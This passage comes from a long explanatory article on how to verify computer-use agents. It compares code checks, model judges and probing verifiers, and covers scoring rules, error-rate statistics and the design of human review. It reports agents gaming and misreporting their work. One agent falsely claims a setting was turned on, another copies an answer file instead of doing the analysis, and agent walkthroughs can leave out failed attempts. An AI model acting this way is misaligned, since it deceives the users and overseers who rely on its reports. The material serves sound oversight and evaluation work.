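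The gap was smaller for individual criteria, at 97.3% agreement against 92.2%, but a single mistake can reverse the verdict on a whole task. Many of the errors the judge has to find barely change the screenshot, such as when an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

The comparison favours code because the researchers left out 17 tasks with criteria that code couldn't reliably check. Code can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the right boxes.

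The figure of 113 also depends on repairs to the code. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 easy tasks and had a model judge each criterion independently of the code. The model and the code disagreed in 159 runs, and in 76 of these the researchers attributed the disagreement to a faulty check. Those 76 runs, about one in six of all 450, exposed faults in code that had already passed its own tests. An automated repair process fixed 68 of the 76 within three attempts. On the 120 human-labelled tasks, the code's agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

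The repair process could change only the checking code and its documentation, so it couldn't make a check pass by altering the task or the saved result. It looked for faults only where the model's verdict differed from the code's, so if both accepted a wrong number, the fault would remain.

Code also gives the same answer every time. When Shi, Sharma and colleagues gave Scale's judge three identical copies of one output, it scored them 0, 0.125 and 0.175. A judge also depends on what the software shows it. One judge gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5 because the text-extraction software had left out the charts, and 0.98 when they were included.

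### One run, two scores

Once each check has a result, someone has to decide how to combine them. OSWorld 2.0 has an average of about 27 checkpoints per task and reports two scores. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the benchmark, gives the formulas. If sᵢ is the score on task i, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of tasks, then

partial score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

all-or-nothing score = (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

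An agent's partial score can be much higher than the rate at which it completes whole tasks. If an agent passes each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints 95% of the time, independently of the others, its expected partial score is 95%, but it completes the whole task only 25% of the time (0.95²⁷).

The best results in *OSWorld 2.0*, from June 2026, show a similar gap. The last column is calculated from the other two.

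| Model | All-or-nothing score | Partial score | Average score on tasks it didn't complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

Comparing one model's 54.8% with another's 18.2% would be meaningless because the scores depend on the scoring rule, and so does the ranking. GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than Opus 4.7 on partial credit because it got further on the tasks it failed, but it finished fewer tasks.

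The all-or-nothing score is closer to what a user cares about. An expense claim with 26 of 27 details right is useless if the missing step is submitting it. But all-or-nothing scoring also increases the effect of a faulty check. According to Shi, Sharma and colleagues, one OSWorld 2.0 task requires the agent to find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files, yet its score depends on a single comparison with a reference file. A leading model scored 0 and two weaker models scored 1.

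Scores under the same rule may not be comparable either. RSIAgent reports results on 82 of the 108 tasks, from the August 2026 release. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses all 108 from the June release, but gives its agent a tool for running shell commands. It also uses one model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, as the agent, the simulated user and the judge for criteria that code can't check. The original experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the simulated user and the judge. The judge accounts for about 11.5% of the total score, so changing it can change the results.

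### Sending a second agent to look

Writing code to check every task takes a lot of work, and nobody can write it in advance for a task a user has just thought of. A second agent can work out what to check from the user's request.

In an example from Cui and colleagues, a user asks an agent to turn on "Do Not Disturb" on an Ubuntu computer. The agent opens the right menu and clicks the switch, but the menu closes and the next screenshot shows only the desktop. The agent reports that the mode is on, although the screenshots don't show whether it is.

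Cui and colleagues' verifier, VAGEN, first looks at the saved screenshots but can't tell from them whether the run succeeded. It then takes a new screenshot of the live desktop and sees a notification that casts doubt on the run. It opens the wrong menu, closes it, opens the right one and finds the switch still off. After confirming this with shell commands, it marks the run as a failure. The check took about ten steps, compared with five for the original run.

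VAGEN starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions that leaves out the agent's plans. If that isn't enough, it asks for earlier screenshots. It runs commands or clicks through the application itself only if the screenshots aren't enough either.

The researchers compared it with judges that read only the record. All the verifiers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the table gives their agreement with human labels on OSWorld.

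| Verifier | Runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Runs by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge that reads only the record | 84.7% | 86.7% |
| ProRe, which relies mainly on probing the application | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| VAGEN | 92.9% | 93.4% |

The published figures for the Claude runs imply that VAGEN wrongly accepted about 11% of the failed runs, a large improvement on the best record-only judge, which accepted about 24%.

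The extra work was moderate by the researchers' measures. On the Claude runs, VAGEN took an average of 17.4 steps per verdict, looked at 11.9 screenshots and wrote 1,218 tokens (short pieces of text). One of the stronger record-only judges looked at 14.1 screenshots and wrote 832 tokens. These counts don't include the time the steps take or the cost of keeping the machine running until the check is over.

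VAGEN's accuracy depended more on operating the interface than on running shell and Python commands. Measured against the benchmark's scripts, its accuracy was 83.1% with both, 82.0% without the commands, and 79.4% without the ability to operate the interface.

### Knowing what to look for

Access to the application doesn't help a verifier that looks in the wrong place. *VeriCUA* tested VAGEN's method with a model of only 4 billion parameters, and it agreed with OSWorld's scripts on 65.3% of runs. A judge that used the same model but saw only screenshots agreed on 71.5%.

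VeriCUA divides the work between two models, a judge and a probe. The judge writes a list of conditions and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The probe then opens the application and looks for evidence on the unresolved ones. In one task, the judge had to confirm that the agent had turned off a presentation program's "Presenter Console". The trained judge told the probe to look under Tools and then Options, and the probe found the setting in two steps. When the instruction named only the condition, the probe took nine steps and did not find it.

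Training also teaches the judge when to look. A correct verdict earns 1 point without probing and 0.7 with it. A wrong verdict costs 0.7 points without probing and 0.3 with it. If p is the chance of being right from the record alone and q is the chance after probing, the expected rewards are

decide now: p − 0.7(1 − p) = 1.7p − 0.7

look first: 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3

If looking would make the judge 90% accurate, it should look whenever p is below about 76%.

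On OSWorld, the trained judge agreed with the scripts on 74.1% of runs without probing and 82.0% when allowed to probe up to twice. GPT-5.4 reached 81.4% with the same probe but used more than twice as many probe tokens. The scripts reject some successful runs, so some of the remaining disagreements may be script errors.

The results on websites were much weaker. VeriCUA agreed with the scripts on 62.75% of web runs, compared with 57.75% for the best record-only judges. With only 100 web runs, the five-point gap may be due to chance. The judge had trained only on desktop tasks, but GPT-5.4 also reached just 58.5% with the web probe. On this evidence, a second agent is much less reliable for browser tasks than VAGEN's desktop results suggest.

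Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested judges on a wider range of work. Their benchmark has 516 labelled runs from 155 tasks in web research, files and databases, and office software. It measures judges by their F1 score:

F1 = 2 × correct acceptances / (2 × correct acceptances + wrong acceptances + wrong rejections)

The example judge in the first section correctly accepted 35 runs, wrongly accepted 15 and wrongly rejected 5, which gives an F1 score of 70/90, or 0.78. In AJ-Bench, judges that could use tools and inspect the environment averaged 0.72, 0.13 higher than judges that could only read. For cost reasons, the researchers tested only two models as judges with tools, and neither was among the strongest available.

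### When the check itself goes wrong

**A verifier can change the state it is checking.** Suppose an agent is asked to mark five invoices as read and misses one. A verifier opens the missed message to confirm it is an invoice, and the mail site marks it as read. If the verifier then returns to the inbox, it finds all five invoices read and passes the run. The verifier should check the inbox list without opening messages, or copy the mailbox's data before doing anything else.

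When Cui and colleagues ran their verifier several times on the same machine, they told it to read without changing anything, and used a second model call to help enforce this. They still recommend an isolated environment with limited permissions. Using an account that can't make changes is safer than relying on an instruction, although on many sites just opening a message marks it as read.

**The state may change after the run ends.** The user may read the fifth invoice on their phone before the verifier checks, or a shop may ship an order that the agent was supposed to cancel. The verifier should check the state as soon as the agent reports that it has finished, and record the time of the check.

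Repeating the agent's actions on a fresh copy doesn't reliably recreate the original final state. The data can differ even when two screenshots are identical, and an unsaved edit may be lost. To get a stable test, VeriCUA kept only runs that gave the same result in six repetitions and ended on nearly identical screens. AJ-Bench excludes office tasks with unstable final states, and web research about shopping or travel because the pages change too quickly. Live websites are probably harder to check than these tests suggest.

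**The verifier may lack access.** An agent checking a phone app may have no terminal, and one checking an order may need the user's login. If it reaches a login page instead of the order history, it should report that it couldn't check the order. VeriCUA's training deducts a full point for a final verdict of "uncertain", more than for any wrong verdict, so the judge always scores better by guessing. This may suit developers who need a score for every training run, but a user deciding whether to repeat a payment needs to know when the result is uncertain.

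### What a correct final state doesn't show

Even a perfect check of the final state confirms only that the right data is there. Pierluca D'Oro and collaborators at Meta demonstrated this with an agent that never looks at the screen. To build it, they ran a leading model on a benchmark, saved one successful run for each task it solved, and replayed the recorded taps, typing and scrolling.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (AI Engineer, 2026), a write-up of D'Oro's talk, reports that the replay scored 71.1% on OSWorld, compared with 70.6% for the model it copied. On MobileWorld, a set of phone tasks, the replay scored 41.5%, compared with 32.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, the source of the recordings. The MobileWorld test covered only 96 of the 201 tasks.

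Replay works because these benchmarks start every attempt from the same state. It can beat the original model because it keeps only the successful recordings and can reuse them every time. A replay agent built from several attempts therefore has the same expected score as the original model would if a task counted as solved whenever any of those attempts succeeded.

The researchers then built DigiWorld, a set of phone apps whose data, appearance and starting screen vary. Replay agents rarely succeeded in these apps, and the original models often failed when only the appearance or the starting screen changed.

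Repeating a test without such changes gives false confidence. In the researchers' simulation, 95% confidence intervals based only on repeated attempts contained the true score about 17% of the time. Intervals that also accounted for differences between configurations and between tasks contained it close to the intended 95% of the time.

A user who wants five invoices marked as read today gets what they need if those five messages change and nothing else does, even if the agent only replayed old clicks. But this result is little evidence that the agent would succeed tomorrow, when the same clicks would mark whichever messages are then in those rows.

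A correct result can also come from cheating. In one of Scale's tasks, an agent had to analyse financial data and write two risk reports. It found the file with the expected answers and copied its text word for word. The reports passed, and only the trajectory could show that the agent had skipped the analysis.

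## Measuring how often the verifier is wrong

Scripts, model judges and agents that inspect the application all make mistakes. Published error rates are a poor guide to how often a developer's own verifier will be wrong, because they were measured on other people's agents and websites. Before relying on a verifier, a developer should have people label some of the runs it will judge and compare the labels with its verdicts.

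### Labelling a sample by hand

1. Draw runs at random from the agent and the sites in use. Labelling only the runs that the verifier accepted takes less work, but it can't reveal any successes that the verifier rejected.
2. Write down rules for doubtful cases first, such as whether a table booked through a different website counts.
3. Give the annotators as much evidence as possible. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, let annotators open the website itself when the screenshots weren't enough.
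4. Have two people label each run separately, without seeing the verdict. When the external annotators in the study by Rosset and colleagues saw the verdict, almost all the labels they changed moved towards it.
5. Keep both sets of labels, then settle the disagreements by discussion or with a third person.
6. Calculate the false positive rate, the false negative rate and kappa against the settled labels. Also calculate the kappa between the two people, using their original labels.
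7. Report an interval with each rate.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *OSWorld-Pro* that having a second person only review the annotator's labels worked badly on long computer tasks. Reviewers could point out particular mistakes but struggled to check everything, so the researchers had them label each run themselves before seeing the annotator's labels.

If the developer changes the verifier after seeing the results, they need new runs to test it on. *AgentHorizon* sets aside 162 of its 1,373 items for this kind of development and leaves them out of the final scores.

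### How little 50 failures can establish

Only failed runs count towards the false positive rate. To collect 50 failures, a developer needs about 83 labelled runs if the agent fails 60% of its tasks, and more than 300 if it fails only 16%.

Suppose the verifier accepts 5 of the 50 failures. The estimated rate is 10%, but another 50 failures would probably give a slightly different figure. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range for the true rate:

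(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of failures and z is 1.96.

| Failures that the verifier accepts | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0–7% |
| 5 of 50 | 10% | 4–21% |
| 20 of 50 | 40% | 28–54% |
| 50 of 500 | 10% | 8–13% |

A verifier that correctly rejects all 50 failures in a test might still accept 7% of failures in the long run. If it wrongly accepts 5 of the 50, the true rate could be 4%, which is good enough for many purposes, or 21%, which usually isn't.

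Running the judge several times on the same runs doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few failed runs. Rosset and colleagues ran their Universal Verifier three times on their external set and report a false positive rate of 0.08 ± 0.01. The ±0.01 shows only how much the verifier's answers vary between repeats. The set has about 89 failures, so the Wilson interval for the rate is wider, from 0.04 to 0.15.

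The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If the sample includes several attempts at one confusing task, the judge may make the same mistake on all of them, and the interval will be too narrow. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had up to four runs of each phone task. They drew 2,000 random samples of tasks, with repeats allowed, and kept each task's runs together. They then recalculated their results for each sample and reported the range that contained the middle 95% of the recalculated values.

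### What the errors do to a success rate

Let s be the true success rate. The verifier accepts most of the successes and some of the failures, so it reports

reported = s(1 − FNR) + (1 − s)FPR

where FNR is the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. On the external set, WebJudge had an FPR of 0.40 and an FNR of 0.12. If an agent truly succeeds on 40% of its tasks, a judge with these rates reports

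0.40 × 0.88 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.352 + 0.240 = 0.592

or 59%. The judge misses few successes, but it adds 24 false ones for every 100 runs.

The size of the error depends on the agent's true success rate. With these rates, the judge overstates success when the true rate is below 77% and understates it when the true rate is higher. It also makes improvements look smaller: if an agent's true rate rises from 40% to 50%, the reported rate rises by only 4.8 points, from 59.2% to 64.0%.

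Solving the equation for s gives a correction:

s = (reported − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

Here that is (0.592 − 0.40) / 0.48, or 0.40, as it should be. But the small denominator magnifies any error in the rates. If the developer estimated the FPR from 50 failures, the true FPR could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.54, which would put the corrected success rate anywhere from 16% to 52%, even if the other two numbers were exact.

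### Why the correction doesn't carry over

Labelling more runs narrows the interval, but the correction still applies only to the agent and tasks in the labelled runs. On Rosset and colleagues' internal set, the same version of WebJudge had an FPR of 0.22 and an FNR of 0.33. Correcting a reported 59.2% with those rates gives 83% instead of 40%. Both sets contain runs by Fara-7B, but the tasks and annotators were different.

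Error rates also change with the agent. Rosset and colleagues used the Universal Verifier to rejudge runs from three benchmarks, each of which has its own verifier. In the table, a benchmark verifier's verdict counts as an error if it differs from the Universal Verifier's outcome verdict.

| Benchmark and agent | Success by the benchmark's verifier | Success by the Universal Verifier | FPR | FNR |
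|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| WebTailBench, Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| WebTailBench, GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The false positive rate is higher for GPT-5 than for Fara-7B on all three benchmarks, possibly because a stronger agent's failures look more like successes.

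If a developer measured the error rates on Fara-7B's runs and used them to correct GPT-5's scores, the WebTailBench score would fall only from 62.5% to 61%, although the Universal Verifier gives 39.9%. The Online-Mind2Web score would rise from 62.0% to 65%, further from the Universal Verifier's 48.6%.

The Universal Verifier is also built on a model, and it rejected nearly a third of the successful runs in the human-labelled sets. Fara-7B's true success rate on WebVoyager is therefore probably higher than 37.9%. Correcting for the Universal Verifier's error rates gives 49% or 55%, depending on which labelled set the rates come from. Neither set contains WebVoyager tasks, so these error rates may not apply to WebVoyager either, but both corrected figures are far below 74.6%.

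Two verifiers can also produce the same success rate while judging many runs differently. The WebTailBench verifier and the Universal Verifier's process score both give Fara-7B a success rate of 39.6% on WebTailBench, but their verdicts differ on 24% of the runs.

### Precision depends on the agent too

AgentRewardBench, from April 2025, was the first large test of judges for web agents. It has 1,302 runs, each labeled by an expert, from four agents on five benchmarks. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges and mainly compared their precision, the share of accepted runs that were real successes. The best judge, which used GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it accepted were failures.

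Precision is 1 minus the false discovery rate, so it also depends on how often the agent succeeds. About 27% of the benchmark runs succeeded. With the same error rates, the judge's precision would be about 96% for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time.

Lù and colleagues also tested the benchmarks' fixed rules. The rules had higher precision, at 83.8%, but marked only 55.9% of the successful runs as successful. Like the strict checks in the previous section, they can reject a correct answer because of its exact wording.

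The effect on a leaderboard is easy to see in the success rates for WebArena, one of the five benchmarks:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts rated GPT-4o nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL, but the judge and the rules both ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher. The judge overstated Qwen2.5-VL's success by 19 points and Llama's by only 5, so subtracting the same amount from every score wouldn't correct the ranking.

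### Equal scores, opposite mistakes

AgentHorizon tests newer judges on much longer tasks, with a median of 121 steps. People recorded themselves carrying out pairs of similar instructions on desktop computers. The researchers created failed runs by matching each recording with the other instruction in its pair. In one failed run, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then colours and exports it correctly. A judge that looks only for a finished logo will accept the run.

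The benchmark measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid runs a judge accepts and the share of invalid runs it rejects. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The table shows results on the harder of the two test sets. Some judges used tools to choose which screenshots to open, while others received the whole run in one request.

| Judge | Valid runs accepted | Invalid runs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
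|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, tools (Codex) | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one request | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, one request | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, tools (OpenCode) | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one request | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, tools (Claude Code) | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |

Given the whole run at once, Qwen and Gemini have almost the same balanced accuracy but would produce very different success rates. For an agent with a true success rate of 40%, the formula above gives a reported rate of 61% with Qwen and 37% with Gemini. A developer who switches from Qwen to Gemini could mistake the lower rate for a decline in the agent.

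The software around the model also matters. Tools helped GPT-5.5 but hurt Qwen, whose score fell to 51.2% with another set of tools, OpenHands. A developer should therefore measure the error rates again after changing the model, the prompt or the tools.

These rates don't apply directly to ordinary runs. The harder set contains the items that three other models most often misjudged, and GPT-5.5 with Codex scored 92.6% on the easier set. All the failures are near misses by people, so the benchmark doesn't include runs where an agent crashes or gets stuck in a loop.

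In the phone study, from August 2026, Wang and colleagues also found opposite mistakes. They combined six judging methods with five models and tested the 30 resulting judges on 931 labelled runs. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. They then looked for runs that at least four of five methods misjudged when using the same model. With GPT-5 mini there were 48 such runs, and in 30 of them the methods had rejected a success. With Qwen2.5-VL there were 78, and in 71 of them the methods had accepted a failure.

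In the same study, balanced accuracy predicted well whether a judge would report accurate success rates, but precision hardly predicted it at all. The judge with the highest precision, 92.3%, recognised only 63.8% of the successes, and the success rates it reported were wrong by an average of 16 percentage points. Another judge had a lower precision, 88.6%, but recognised 91.7% of the successes, and its average error was 4 points.

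Precision may matter more when the verdicts are used to train an agent, because a false acceptance rewards a failure. Wang and colleagues trained agents with two equally accurate judges. When they compared each agent's best saved version, the agent trained with the more precise judge did better. The final versions tied on the full set of tasks, so the evidence is weak.

### What a judge needs to see

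AgentHorizon tests how well a judge performs without part of its input. With the instruction and the final screenshot but no action log, the judge's balanced accuracy was 49.1%, no better than chance. With the instruction and the log but no screenshots, it was 57.7%. Without the instruction, the judge accepted almost everything, because the recordings show competent people finishing some task.

Phone tasks are shorter, so a few screenshots cover more of each one. Wang and colleagues built a simple judge that receives the instruction, the actions and evenly spaced screenshots. They then varied its other inputs, using two models.

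| Input | Accuracy with Qwen2.5-VL | Accuracy with GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| 3 full-size screenshots | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| 3 full-size screenshots and the screen's structure as text | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| 3 full-size screenshots and the agent's reasoning | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| 3 full-size screenshots, structure and reasoning | 84.1% | 89.9% |
| 16 screenshots at 1/4 resolution | 86.5% | 91.2% |
| 48 screenshots at 1/16 resolution | 85.6% | 90.6% |
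| 192 screenshots at 1/64 resolution | 82.3% | 86.6% |

The settings in the last three rows take about the same amount of processing, so the developer has to choose between more pictures and sharper ones. Sixteen fairly sharp pictures worked best. The judge probably couldn't read much of the text at the lowest resolution.

The screen's structure made little difference, and the agent's reasoning helped only GPT-5 mini. That small gain doesn't justify trusting the reasoning, because these agents weren't trying to mislead the judge.

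Giving a verifier more input can lower its precision. In AgentRewardBench, a GPT-4o mini judge had a precision of 64.5% with the final screenshot, but 62.1% when it also received the page's accessibility tree. With neither, its precision was still 60.7%, so it was relying mostly on what the agent had done and written.

### Judging every step

A judge can be right about the result but wrong about how the agent got there. OSWorld-Pro tests this with 67,264 human labels for individual steps in 305 long tasks on Linux computers, which it divides into 2,814 subgoals. For each step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

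The table compares the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, with an independent human reviewer. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" so that the more common answer doesn't dominate.

| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
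| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge is nearly as good as a person at recognising a completed subgoal, but much worse at recognising an impossible one, and more reasoning made it worse still. The annotators called 15.3% of cases infeasible, while the judge called 9.7% infeasible without explicit reasoning and only 5.1% at the highest reasoning setting. A developer who uses such a judge to score an agent's process could end up blaming the agent for obstacles it couldn't remove.

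Small errors on subgoals also add up. The judge gets the final status of 94.1% of subgoals right, and a task has about nine of them. If the errors were independent, it would get every subgoal right in only about 57% of tasks. The true share is probably higher, because each subgoal depends on the one before and errors tend to cluster. But *OSWorld-Pro* ranks agents by the share of tasks in which they complete every feasible subgoal, and its top four agents are only two percentage points apart, so the judge's errors could easily change their order.

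### When people disagree

All these error rates treat the human labels as correct, but annotators often disagree. In AgentRewardBench, which measured agreement for only one agent on one benchmark, the two original labels matched 89.3% of the time. In the phone study, they matched 88.4% of the time. In Rosset and colleagues' external set, the annotators disagreed about the outcome of 22 of the 106 runs before they saw the verifier's verdict.

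Mistakes in the annotators' labels can make a good judge look bad. Suppose that 40 of 100 runs succeeded and a perfect judge classifies every one correctly. If the annotators mislabel a tenth of the successes and a tenth of the failures, they will call 42 runs successes and 58 runs failures. The perfect judge will then seem to have an FPR of 4/58, or 7%, and an FNR of 6/42, or 14%.

Mistakes that the judge and the annotators share have the opposite effect, because the comparison counts them as agreements. One of Rosset and colleagues' annotators gave an agent credit for listing the services at a UPS pick-up point because they sounded like normal UPS services, although no screenshot showed them. A judge could easily make the same assumption.

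Better annotators can't settle every disagreement, because some tasks have no single right answer. A user asks where the NeurIPS 2025 conference is taking place, and the agent names the main venue but omits the second one in Mexico City. Another user asks for a table through Resy, and the agent books the right table through OpenTable. Rosset and colleagues assume that most users care mainly about getting the table, but a user with Resy credit might disagree, and the recording doesn't show which kind of user gave the instruction.

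The same problem affects individual steps. An option that an agent can't find may not exist, or it may be in an unopened menu. If an agent adds a feature to a program but introduces a bug, people may reasonably disagree about whether that is progress. In OSWorld-Pro, the kappa between annotators and reviewers was 0.847 for feasibility and 0.869 for progress, compared with 0.940 for completion.

Some researchers remove doubtful cases. AgentHorizon dropped 327 of its 850 correctly matched recordings because reviewers couldn't resolve their concerns about them. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but a judge in everyday use still has to deal with such cases.

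It is better to let annotators mark a run as ambiguous and then calculate the error rates under both readings. Suppose the verifier accepts 5 of 50 clear failures and 6 of 8 ambiguous runs. If the ambiguous runs count as successes, its false positive rate is 5/50, or 10%. If they count as failures, the rate is 11/58, or 19%. The developer should report both rates and the number of ambiguous runs. If the agent's users would usually accept one reading, the developer can add that reading to the labelling rules before the next sample.

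## Deciding what a person must review

Even when a verifier's error rates are known, a person has to check some runs. A developer has to decide which runs the person reviews and how much of each run to show them.

### Selected evidence or the full log

Google (2025) launched Antigravity, a tool for managing coding agents, and advised users to "verify with Artifacts, not logs", arguing that scrolling through an agent's raw tool calls is tedious. An artifact is something the agent prepares for the user, such as a plan, a task list, a screenshot or a browser recording. In a tutorial, Google has an agent build and test a conference website. The agent writes a plan for the user to approve, updates a task list as it works, and finishes with a "walkthrough" that lists the completed features and the results of its own tests.

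The agent chooses what goes into the walkthrough. If the site's search box failed twice before it worked, or the agent never tried it, the agent can leave this out and the walkthrough can still look complete. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, finds that users must either rely on the agent's possibly inaccurate report or inspect the record themselves.

Google is right that full logs are hard to use. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology firm to supervise Magentic-UI, a browser agent that displays its plan, every action and regular screenshots. Each person ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent at any time. The result was wrong in one of nine finished runs for ordering a pizza, five of ten for listing tuna recipes, and ten of twelve for comparing aquarium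 ticket prices. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

A full log can also mislead. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart when only two were there, and the participant believed it.

### A short package linked to the full record

One compromise is to give the reviewer a short summary and link each claim in it to the recorded events behind it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this on approval requests in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

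Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests, using one of four displays.

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original rules and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
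| The same facts, with a summary linked to the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the gain from organising it is less certain. After adjustment, the linked summary reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When violations depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each display.

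The facts in the linked summary came from a recorder that doesn't rely on the agent's account. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a similar display without such a recorder. It listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unmet or unknown, and linked each to the screenshots. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick next to it.

Twelve people judged finished runs with this display and with the ordinary one. They were right 37 times out of 48 with the new display and 35 times with the ordinary one. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one.

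The software around the agent should therefore assemble the package, using a record that the agent can't edit. The package should include:

- the user's request in its original words
- the final state, from a readback
- every error and failed attempt
- any requirement for which the record holds no evidence
- a link from each item to the matching point in the full record

The reviewer should then open the evidence. In *Your coding agent should watch its own work run*, a developer describes looking at the agent's screenshots rather than its summary of them.

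### How many runs reach a person

Suppose an agent finishes 100 runs, of which 60 truly succeeded. The table compares a strict verifier, which has the error rates of the Universal Verifier, with a lenient one, which has those of WebJudge. Both sets of error rates come from the external set of Rosset and colleagues.

| Expected number of runs | Strict (FPR 0.08, FNR 0.31) | Lenient (FPR 0.40, FNR 0.12) |
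|---|---|---|
| Accepted, truly succeeded | 41.4 | 52.8 |
| Accepted, truly failed | 3.2 | 16.0 |
| **All accepted** | **44.6** | **68.8** |
| Rejected, truly succeeded | 18.6 | 7.2 |
| Rejected, truly failed | 36.8 | 24.0 |
| **All rejected** | **55.4** | **31.2** |

If a person reviews every rejected run and no others, the strict verifier leads to about 55 reviews and misses 3 failures, while the lenient one leads to about 31 reviews and misses 16. The strict verifier catches 13 more failures with about 24 more reviews, which is just under two extra reviews per failure. It is the better choice if missing a failure is worse than doing two extra reviews.

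The lenient verifier is often good enough for a small layout change, because somebody will probably notice a heading that is slightly out of place and can undo the change in a minute. The strict verifier is better for a payment, because a missed failure may mean that a supplier goes unpaid or that money goes to the wrong account.

Even the strict verifier accepts too many failed payments to be used alone. Three of the 45 payments it accepted had failed, so the software should also compare each payment with the account's records. About 19 of the payments it rejected had gone through correctly. After a rejection, a person should check the payment history, and the software should never retry automatically, because that could make the same payment twice.

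The workload also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If 90 of the 100 runs had succeeded, the strict verifier would reject about 37, and three-quarters of those would be successful runs. Reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong may stop looking closely.

### Where to place the review

A person should review any irreversible action, such as a payment, before the agent takes it, because a verifier that judges finished runs can't stop it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that approval prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. The approval should also cover the exact details, so if the agent later changes the amount or the recipient, the software should ask again.

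These prompts need to be rare. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Some reports involved both problems. A sensible compromise is to let the agent read pages freely and ask only before it changes something important.

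Long tasks may also need a check partway through. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that weighs the time a person spends checking against the time lost when the agent has to redo work after a mistake. In a test with 48 people, pausing at the model's checkpoints cut the average completion time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 participants preferred the checkpoints.

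After a rejected or uncertain run, a person should review it if the agent may have changed something or if someone will rely on the result. An agent that fails to find a restaurant's opening hours can search again, but if nobody knows whether it cancelled a flight, a person should look at the booking.

Someone should also review a random sample of the accepted runs. Otherwise, the developer may never learn that the verifier has started accepting failed runs, for example after a website changes its design. The software should draw the sample after the runs finish, so that the agent can't know which ones a person will check.

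### What a random sample can reveal

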